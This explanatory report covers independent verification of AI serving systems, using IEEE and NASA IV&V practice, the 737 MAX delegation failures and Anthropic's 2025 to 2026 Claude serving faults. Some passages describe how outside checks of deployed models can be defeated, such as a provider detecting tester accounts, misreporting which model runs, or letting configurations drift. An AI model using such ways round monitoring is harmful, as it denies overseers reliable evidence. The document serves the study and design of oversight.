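# Third-party verification of the systems AI developers use to serve models, keep logs and control access

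## What is checked, and what makes a check independent

Companies that offer AI models to the public run them on machines the public never sees. These companies make claims about which model answered a request, which safety filters ran, what the company recorded, and who on its staff can read the record or change the system. Third-party verification means someone other than the company and its customers checks whether such claims are true.

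Outside accountants audit company books and laboratories test toys and appliances, but outside checking of AI is newer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving auditors privileged access to a developer's private information to judge whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness are accurate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. When developers gave more access, they did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

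### One request through the serving stack

The serving stack is everything between a user's request and the answer. For example, a nurse might ask a chatbot for the highest safe daily dose of paracetamol. Her login ties the question to an account. The question first reaches a gateway, the internet-facing server, which checks that the account may use the service and has not exceeded its limit. A router then chooses the model that will answer, which may be a large model, a small cheap one, or a trial version that only a fraction of users get. Next, the software puts a system prompt before her question. This prompt contains standing instructions from the company, which she normally does not see. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to spot dangerous requests, scores the text and either blocks it or lets it through.

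Inference software then runs the model, a very large set of learned numbers called weights, on specialised chips to produce an answer. An output filter scores the answer. Finally, the system writes a log entry, which may contain the whole conversation or only the time, the account and the model's name. Companies arrange these parts differently, and outsiders seldom know exactly how.

Each part gives rise to claims of its own, and each claim calls for its own evidence.

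| Part of the stack | A claim a developer might make | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | "Only these staff can read this conversation." | The permission list in the live system, the record of past access, and a failed attempt from an account that lacks permission |
| Gateway | "No request reaches a model by any other route." | The network settings of the live machines, and failed attempts to reach the model servers directly |
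| Router | "Customers get the model they selected." | The routing rules in force, with their history of changes, set against a sample of routing records |
| System prompt | "These are the instructions we published." | The text that the live service loads, compared with the published text, and the approval for each change |
| Input filter | "The weapons filter runs on every request." | Test requests from ordinary accounts that ought to trigger it, and the threshold set on the live machines |
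| Model | "This is the model we evaluated." | A digital fingerprint of the weights in use that matches the fingerprint of the evaluated weights |
| Output filter | "The filter stops harmful answers." | The same requests with the filter on and with it off |
| Log entry | "We record every request." | Requests that the checker sends at times of its own choosing, each of which should turn up in the log |

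The nurse could collect almost none of this evidence. A skilled outsider with an ordinary account can probe the filters and statistically compare the model's answers with those of a trusted reference copy. But a company that recognised the tester's account could treat it better than other accounts.

A model's weights can stay the same while the system around them changes, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. They point out that switching on a new tool, relaxing a filter's threshold or changing the routing for some users at some hours can materially alter how much harm a system can do. So a checker who has confirmed that the model is the one that was evaluated still has to show that customers use the tested configuration, and that it will stay in place long enough for the finding to be useful.

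### Verification and validation

All eight claims are matters for verification. A checker could confirm every one of them and the nurse could still get a wrong dose.

IEEE 1012, a standard maintained by the engineering association IEEE, distinguishes verification from validation. In the 2005 edition (IEEE, 2005), verification provides objective evidence of whether software and the process behind it conform to their requirements. Validation provides evidence of whether the software solves the right problem and satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) keeps this distinction.

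Suppose a developer specifies that the input filter must block any message that asks for the maximum dose of a drug on a given list. A tester sends a thousand such messages, and the filter blocks them all. The tester also sends a thousand harmless messages, and they all pass. The filter meets its specification, so it passes verification. But when the filter is put into use, a nurse who asks for a maximum dose is refused, while somebody who misspells the drug's name gets an answer. The filter fails validation because the specification was wrong, even though the engineers built it correctly.

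Other sources define verification and validation slightly differently. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines verification as confirming that a claim, typically about something that has already happened, is truthful. It defines validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming any specific claim or commitment. These senses are broadly compatible, since "the filter meets its specification" is itself a claim that is true or false.

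Practitioners do not always distinguish verification from validation. A committee that examined Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s noted in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* that practitioners treated the two as one activity. The distinction is useful for AI services because a company can truthfully report that a system passed verification even if it serves its users badly. Verification also has less to check against, because nobody has fully specified what a model learned from data should answer.

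### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is verification and validation done by a body separate from the developer. IEEE requires separation in three respects, each of which guards against a different way a check can fail.

Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem and did not build the system themselves. This helps them catch subtle errors that people too close to the design miss. The same principle applies to tools, so checkers who use the developer's test software must first test it, since a fault in it could hide the faults they are looking for. An AI evaluator that runs the developer's test set on the developer's test software faces this risk.

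Managerial independence means that the checkers decide which parts to examine, how and when, and that they report to the programme's management and the developers at the same time, without needing anyone's prior approval. This prevents the developers from steering the checkers away from weak spots or holding back the results.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, when a project is running late, the organisation can divert that money to fixing the product, or leave the checkers worried that it might.

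Independence comes in degrees. IEEE describes five common arrangements and grades each of them.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the contractor running the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
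| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, who sit in on the developers' own reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The grades are debatable. IEEE counts the modified arrangement as financially independent because the checkers have a separate budget. The National Academies committee considered it less independent, noting that the checkers take both direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers do. The committee seems to be right, because a separate budget protects this year's money but does not stop the organisation from hiring a more lenient checker next year. An evaluator hired by the AI developer it evaluates is in much the same position.

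The word "embedded" can mislead because its meaning in AI differs from its meaning in IEEE 1012, where it describes the developer's own employees. In AI, an embedded evaluator is an outsider who works for a period inside the developer's premises and systems, which comes closer to IEEE's integrated arrangement.

Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could act on them. They also said that having a capable team present made developers more careful. This is testimony from one service, not a measurement, but it explains why someone would accept a less independent team.

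### First, second and third parties

Checks can also be classified by the checker's relation to what is being checked. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a first-party check is done by whoever provides the thing. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control therefore performs a first-party check, even if the consultant comes from an outside firm. A regulator that protects consumers can count as a second party, because it represents users.

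Writers on AI use these terms in different ways. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a firm that a developer pays to test its model can be a third party if the firm runs its own affairs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also treats such a firm as a third party, and gives the example of a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the firm an "external" auditor and keeps "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired, such as journalists and regulators. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls it a second party because it has a contract with the developer.

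Readers can therefore learn very little from the phrase "third-party audit" on a company's website. Raji and colleagues see this confusion as a reason to examine the actual arrangements rather than the labels, which seems right. It is simplest to keep ISO/IEC's meaning of "third party" and state separately who hired each checker.

### Three kinds of evidence

To check a claim such as "only these staff can read this conversation", a checker can rely on what people tell it, what it examines itself, or mathematics.

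Documents and interviews are the easiest evidence to collect. The company hands over its access policy and a list of names, an administrator explains how approvals work, and an executive may sign a written confirmation. This evidence can show who decided something and why, which no test will reveal. But its reliability depends on the honesty and competence of the people who supply it. IEEE allows checkers to review a developer's own test results when nothing better is available, but notes that this is "not a totally independent analysis".

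In direct inspection and testing, the checker reads the permission list off the live system and tries to open a conversation from an account that should not be able to. This reveals when a written policy is not being followed, but the checker sees only some machines on some days. Testing from outside also misses any error that leaves no trace in the output, a limit IEEE records too.

Cryptographic or statistical proof reduces how much the checker has to take on trust. A company can encrypt conversations so that only one particular program can open them, and a chip can sign a statement about which program it has loaded (remote attestation). The checker then no longer has to trust the administrator, but does have to trust the chip's maker.

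Statistical proof makes concealment improbable. Suppose a system randomly fails to log a share *p* of all requests, and a checker sends *n* requests and looks for them in the log. The chance that all of them appear, leaving the gap undetected, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one request in a hundred goes missing, 300 test requests leave a chance of about 5 per cent that the checker notices nothing. The calculation holds only if the company cannot tell which requests come from the checker.

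That proviso matters for nearly every technical method. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models while they serve requests. Fifteen already had some commercial technology in production, but Ansari found that they were ready only if the deployer cooperates, and the threats he considers include a deployer that lies about which model is running. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. The readiness ratings are one researcher's judgement; a second rater reviewed seven and agreed on five.

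Each proof also covers only a narrow claim. A signed statement that a machine has loaded a certain program doesn't show that the program is any good, which is again the gap between verification and validation. A proof about one machine also can't show that no other machines exist. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem: at high levels of assurance, the hard part is confirming that the company has left out nothing material.

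### What the checker sees, and who controls the checker

Two questions are more useful than a check's label for understanding it: what can the checker see, and who decides what it sees, pays it and publishes its findings?

The usual scale for how much a checker can see has three steps. With black-box access, a checker sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access opens everything, including the weights and the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and who therefore have an interest in asking for more access. But Raji and colleagues had already come to a similar view by surveying audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental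 protection. Every system they surveyed gave the auditor some access to confidential information, in sharp contrast to outside oversight of AI products.

Payment is what most often compromises a verifier that is independent on paper. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* requires an outside check on every very high-risk, complex IT project at the university, and makes the organisation that develops the project pay for all of it. Brundage and colleagues hold that an auditor's fee should never depend on its result, but concede that this is not enough, because an auditor may still suspect that the next contract or continued access depends on a favourable report. A Malaysian government guide, JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, calls for independence "both in reality and perceptions", which is hard to achieve when the verifier's client is also the organisation being checked.

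An otherwise independent audit can lose its independence if the audited company controls publication. HireVue, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, hired the consulting firm ORCAA to audit its product. Conflicting accounts followed, which Raji and colleagues cite as an example of what can happen when the audited company manages the release of an auditor's work.

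## NASA's independent verification programme

NASA has had a separate organisation to check its mission software since 1993. Its history shows that making checkers independent of developers takes a lot of effort, and little has been done to measure the benefit.

### From Challenger to a separate organisation

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The inquiries that followed also looked at who checked the Shuttle's software, although software had not caused the accident. A National Research Council panel reported in 1988 that IBM, which wrote the flight software, was also carrying out its supposedly independent verification. In May of that year, NASA extended a contract with another company, Intermetrics, to check the software.

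The Shuttle programme office controlled the contract and soon wanted to end it. The team shrank from 40 people to 24, and the office planned to abolish it by October 1992 because it thought the software had matured and the $3.2 million a year could be better spent elsewhere. But *Space Shuttle* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, had called for independent oversight of the software.

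NASA asked the National Research Council for advice. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson chaired the Council's committee, whose views on independence appear above. Its report, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), recommended keeping the checkers, and NASA agreed. The committee also found that the checkers had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. The programme office gave them their budget and direction, and a Shuttle software board decided which functions they could investigate. The committee noted this in recommending that responsibility for the checkers move outside the Shuttle programme.

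The present programme is in Fairmont, West Virginia. Congress influenced the location through a budget law that required NASA to provide $10 million to West Virginia University for a verification facility.

### Who selects the missions, pays and receives the findings

NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, requires IV&V for two categories of mission. The first covers human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and projects with significant radioactive material or comparable risks. The second covers projects whose payload NASA has put in one of its two strictest risk classes, if they cost between $250 million and $1 billion or cost less but are high priority.

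Under an earlier version of the rule, NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance could add other missions to the programme. That power now belongs to the head of the directorate responsible for the missions, so it has moved from the safety side of the agency to the side that flies spacecraft.

A project on the list may still go unchecked. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes how selection worked at the time. The chief engineer's office picked the projects whose software was most likely to fail and would do the most damage if it did. A board chaired by the safety chief then recommended which of them to fund. For 2014, the agency identified 17 projects and funded 13, which it could do only because Congress added $7.8 million. A project without funding must pay for the check itself,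 which weakens the checkers' financial independence, or ask for a waiver.

The programme has its own budget, but that does not protect it from a general shortage of money or from poor spending. In 2013 it cost $37.5 million, of which $12.3 million went on facilities and administration. The inspector general calculated that over twenty years NASA had spent $82.8 million on running a building it did not own, including $993,000 on a new roof. In May 2014, 224 of the 273 people doing the verification work were contractors rather than civil servants.

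According to NASA, the programme belongs administratively to the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland and takes functional guidance from the safety office at headquarters. Goddard also develops spacecraft, so it is one of the organisations whose software the programme checks. The guidance from headquarters partly offsets this. The analysts send their results to a project's managers, engineers and software assurance staff.

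### How the analysts work

NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) sets out the procedure. Suppose a spacecraft uses a gyroscope to track which way it is pointing, and its specification requires the software to switch to a spare within two seconds if the gyroscope gives impossible readings.

The analysts first decide whether to examine this function. They score each part of the system for the impact and likelihood of a failure, and concentrate on the parts that score highest. If a spacecraft loses track of its orientation, the mission may fail, so the gyroscope function would probably qualify. The analysts negotiate their plan with the project, and NASA's safety authority has to agree to it. They revise the scores as the design changes.

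Next, before anyone has written much code, the analysts check whether the requirement is correct, complete, testable and consistent with the others. They might notice that nobody has defined an "impossible" reading or said what should happen if the spare fails too. Under the framework, analysts should develop their own understanding of the spacecraft and its purpose, so that they can validate the requirement as well as verify the software against it.

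Then they trace the requirement forward, through the design to the lines of code that carry it out, to find anything the developers left out. They also trace backward from the code to find functions that are not covered by any requirement. The analysts run analysis tools on the code and look at how it behaves when other parts of the spacecraft fail.

For testing, the analysts mostly review the project's own tests. They check that every requirement in their scope has a test or some other proof, that the inputs include rare, invalid and borderline values, and that the simulator is realistic enough. For the gyroscope, they would expect a reading just inside the permitted range and another just outside it. They also review the test results. The programme can run independent tests in its own laboratory, but its procedure devotes far more space to reviewing projects' tests. NASA once had to revise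 the framework because analysts had concentrated on tests and overlooked requirements that a project proved by inspection, analysis or demonstration.

When the analysts find a fault, they write an issue report and grade the fault by severity. Colleagues review reports in the two most serious grades before they go to the project, and the analysts track each issue until it is closed. The analysts can recommend that a project not proceed to its next stage, but the project's managers decide. The National Research Council explained that the Shuttle programme could fly with a known software error if it signed a waiver accepting the error as a tolerable risk.

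### Defects found, and at what cost

The fullest count of results comes from the Shuttle. Between May 1988 and mid-1992, the Intermetrics team and its subcontractor wrote or prompted 37 error reports. The National Research Council counted 12 in the highest class, errors that could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, and three more that would have been as dangerous if operating procedures or physical limits had not ruled them out. One of the 12 could have shut down all the main engines. Three others could have destroyed the Shuttle and killed its crew if the backup software had taken over while the astronauts were aborting an ascent. These four errors arose between IBM's primary software and Rockwell's backup software, where neither company had much reason to look.

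If the programme had cost $3.2 million every year, finding each of the 12 errors would have cost a little over $1 million. The actual cost was higher because the team was larger at first. The Shuttle's flight software cost more than $100 million a year, and NASA estimated that a replacement Shuttle would cost about $2 billion. If even one of the errors would otherwise have destroyed a Shuttle, the programme saved many times what it cost.

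Nobody knows whether any of the 12 errors would have caused harm. The severity classes ignore how likely an error is to occur, and some of the 12 may have needed a very improbable chain of events. There was no comparison group, so the developers might have found some of the errors later. NASA had also told the committee not to evaluate Intermetrics. The committee called this restriction difficult because the case for keeping the checkers rested partly on their skill. IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center all objected that the evidence did not justify calling the process inadequate without IV&V. The committee replied that it had judged the whole process, not any one organisation's part.

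The checkers also missed a fault in a routine for calculating rendezvous manoeuvres. The routine failed in May 1992, during the first flight of the Shuttle Endeavour, because it compared high-precision numbers with low-precision limits. The crew almost had to abandon the rescue of a satellite. The committee used this error to argue that the checkers should examine some functions classed as non-critical. Assessing criticality saves effort, but it can also lead analysts to skip functions that contain faults.

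In 2009 NASA identified a communications satellite, TDRS-K, as a candidate for IV&V but did not have the money for it. The project arranged its own extra checking, which was technically independent but not managerially or financially independent. After launch, noise from a gyroscope interfered with getting the satellite into its proper orbit, and controllers had to send up a software correction. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the IV&V programme had listed "achieving orbit" as high-risk and could have examined the relevant software, but conceded that the programme might not have caught the fault.

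This is thin evidence for a programme that has run for three decades. It consists of one count without a control and one anecdote, and neither shows how many defects the programme prevents on a typical mission. The Shuttle count supports the narrower conclusion that competent outsiders found dangerous errors that the developers' process had not caught by then, especially at the interfaces between two companies' work.

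### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Before she chaired the Shuttle committee, Leveson helped test whether separate teams make mistakes independently. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program, running all the versions together and taking a majority vote. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

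Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote the versions from the same specification for a system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran every version on one million further inputs.

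The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. At the 99 per cent confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

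The programmers had made mistakes at the same difficult points without copying from one another. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but gives wrong answers when the computer keeps only a limited number of digits.

The experiment used students and one small program, so its numbers do not carry over to other software. Supporters of the voting method attacked it, and Knight and Leveson defended their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could show that program versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, and that the other arguments for independence were too weak to treat it as an axiom.

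The experiment compared programmers with each other, but the same reasoning applies to developers and checkers. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and the developers and the checkers would each miss ten. About one fault gets past both groups if their misses are unrelated, but all ten do if the same faults are hard for everyone. Giving the checkers a separate budget and manager does not reduce this overlap. They have to use different tools and tests from the developers, and they have to question the specification, which all 27 programmers shared. NASA insists that analysts form their own understanding of a mission, which is a partial remedy.

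The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made this easy. Versions from one model, or from models trained on similar text, may well share more blind spots than the 27 students did. The same doubt applies when a checker uses a developer's model to examine that developer's system.

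### Boeing's delegates on the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. It once appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with its own specialists. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing chose, paid and managed the engineers, and the FAA supervised their unit as a whole. This is close to what IEEE calls internal verification. One large difference is that Boeing's engineers could approve work on the government's behalf, whereas NASA's analysts can only advise.

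The MAX's new flight-control software, MCAS, could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. It contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had delegated a high proportion of the approvals to Boeing's unit. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the delegates. In September 2020, the final report of the House of Representatives' transport committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the delegates who responded had perceived such pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A Boeing test pilot had also taken more than ten seconds to respond when software like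 MCAS misfired in a simulator, and he considered the result catastrophic. Several delegates knew about this but did not tell the FAA.

Not every inquiry blamed delegation itself. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and should be improved rather than replaced. That view has a practical basis, since the manufacturer employs many of the people who understand the aircraft best, and the FAA would need far more staff to do without them. But using Boeing's engineers does not require letting Boeing control their careers.

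In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual delegates and prohibited managers from interfering with their work. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing's unit in February 2024 found that the company had reorganised it and reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through delegates' pay and furlough rankings.

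## Claude's serving faults of 2025 and the assumptions of software assurance

NASA's analysts check hand-written software against a specification. An AI service contains plenty of hand-written software too, but it surrounds a model trained on data. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail how such a service can fail. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's serving stack made some of its Claude models' answers worse.

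### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September | 0.8 per cent at first, 16 per cent in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for the Opus models, until 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Not published |
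| Compiler fault in token selection | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) until 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

The routing fault began while Anthropic was preparing servers for inputs of up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The router sent some short requests to these servers, which answered them less well. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across machines, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, with the worst hour coming two days later. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

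The routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up questions tended to go to the server that had handled the first. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were less exposed. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused the corrupted output. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

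The compiler fault had a longer history. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, different steps gave different results for which token was the most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

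In August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code, fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. Unknown to them, the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

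### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also make spot checks and try new software on small groups first. These checks missed the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

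Random noise can hide a routing fault from a benchmark test. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, but only 60 per cent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, and the tester would need about 250,000 questions to reduce that noise to half the size of the drop. If 16 per cent of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points. A test of 1,000 questions would probably reveal that drop, but only if the tester ran it on the live service while misrouting was at that level. Sticky routing makes detection even harder, because all the questions from one account may reach healthy servers.

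Users noticed the faults before the benchmarks showed them, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not connect them with that day's load-balancing change because the change looked standard. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic restricts how and when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. This protects people like the nurse who asked about paracetamol, but it also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. An outside investigator would face the same conflict, though more for some faults than for others. A record of each request's length and the type of server that handled it would have exposed the misrouting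 without anyone reading a conversation. Software can scan answers for unexpected characters, and Anthropic has added such tests to its release process, but somebody has to read the answers to notice when they are only slightly worse.

Anthropic's public account also changed as the investigation went on. The company's notice of 9 September, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), described the routing fault as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. The postmortem then gave 16 September as the date by which the routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform. A customer who trusted the first notice would have believed the problem was over a week before that date.

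Even so, Anthropic's postmortem gave customers a lot of information. By comparison, the opening entry of OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice of 27 October, listed three affected services and gave no cause, though a company may know little in the first minutes of an incident. But all the figures in the postmortem come from Anthropic. The company also says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, which customers cannot check directly.

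### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble the next year. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users' symptoms varied widely depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the problems to three changes to the software around the model.

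On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had produced slightly worse answers and much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. The software had done what its designers specified, so this was a failure of validation, not verification.

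On 26 March, engineers released a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the fault from the engineers, who took more than a week to confirm the cause.

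On 16 April Anthropic instructed Claude in its system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. In a broader set of evaluations run later, the instruction lowered the score on one by 3 per cent, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

These six problems bear on six assumptions that engineers make when they check conventional software.

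### A specification complete enough to trace

Tracing a requirement through the design to the code, as NASA's analysts do, depends on a specification that covers what the system should do. No such specification exists for a model. To prevent the stray Thai words, a rule could forbid Thai in answers to English questions, but it would also stop Claude from translating a sentence into Thai, and the rule's list of exceptions would never end. Even if the list were complete, its entries would not correspond to lines of code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by a committee that is writing an aviation standard for machine learning, likewise notes that humans cannot directly understand the complex design of a learned model or trace its details back to what the aircraft needs.

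Measurable targets can replace part of the missing specification. For example, a developer might require a model to answer 98 per cent of an agreed set of dosage questions correctly. A checker can then trace the users' need to the question set, the target and the test result. This is weaker than tracing a requirement to code, because the question set may leave out something important, such as misspelled drug names.

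### The same input gives the same output

This assumption fails by default, although engineers can restore much of it. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks at random among likely tokens. A customer can often turn this off by setting a value called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Answers still vary after that because of rounding.

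Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a word's score is the sum of 100 and four numbers of 0.4 each. If the computer starts with 100, each addition of 0.4 gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100, so the total stays at 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, then 101.6, which it rounds to 102. A rival word with a score of 101 would outscore this word only in the first case. Rounding on real chips is usually finer, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, so rounding can change which of two nearly tied words scores higher. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that once one word differs, the rest of the text can diverge completely.

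Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order of additions changes mainly because chips split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, not because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, as many people assume. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results every time. But the result for one row changed when it was multiplied as part of a batch of 2,048 rows instead of alone. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their requests can change the nurse's answer.

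*LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. *Grounded Inference* (2026) adds network delays and chip temperature as causes when a calculation runs across several machines. Thinking Machines Lab left communication between machines out of its analysis, so the two accounts are compatible. On either account, even if Anthropic never reduces quality when its servers are busy, as it has stated, load can still alter the wording of Claude's answers unless the company has taken special measures.

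Hardware and software versions matter too. *Grounded Inference* cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which switching to a different inference program, with the same model and hardware, moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. Both rounding and the programs' different default settings contribute to the difference. A benchmark score therefore means little unless the tester states which software ran the model.

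Engineers can make answers repeatable by fixing the order of the additions, though this usually slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test of SGLang, a widely used inference program. Across 50 trials, one set of prompts produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and only one in the deterministic mode.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test, with less reassuring results. It compared the raw scores for the next token bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the program divided a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With Google's small Gemma 3 model, all four deterministic configurations tested, two each from SGLang and its rival vLLM, produced mismatches in every category. With a small Llama model, three of the four matched throughout.

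Qin and colleagues then wrote their own inference program, Vosti, and proved mathematically that it is deterministic. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it ran more slowly than the normal modes of the other two. They caution that a deterministic program can still be consistently wrong. Their proof also assumes that the compiler is correct, and Anthropic's most elusive fault was in a compiler, though a different one.

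When a checker cannot repeat a run exactly, it can compare the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) does, or use statistical tests that allow for variation.

### The tested system is the running system

Anthropic's staff tried out a version of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and in 2025 the router sent some customers to servers set up for a different purpose. This assumption failed in both years, and machine learning had little to do with it. Any large online service runs on many machines, which can end up configured differently. But a conventional program on a misconfigured server will often crash or report an error, while Claude returned a fluent answer that was somewhat worse.

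The remedy is to test the live service. Anthropic promised in 2025 to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and in 2026 to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. An outside checker has to sample the service across many accounts, hours and platforms, or obtain technical proof of what each machine has loaded.

### Test coverage says something about untested inputs

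People who test conventional software measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests exercise. A program usually treats inputs that follow the same branch in the same way, so one test can stand for many inputs. This is why NASA's analysts can learn so much from a reading on each side of a limit. Code coverage is close to useless as a measure of what a model will do, because almost every request passes through the same lines of code. One question about the weather can exercise nearly all of them without showing anything about how the model would answer a question on paracetamol.

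Random sampling can replace some of what is lost. If a checker draws 1,000 questions at random from real use and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A service that handles ten million questions a day could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily at that rate. The figure also does not apply to kinds of question missing from the sample, or to an attacker who searches for questions that produce dangerous answers.
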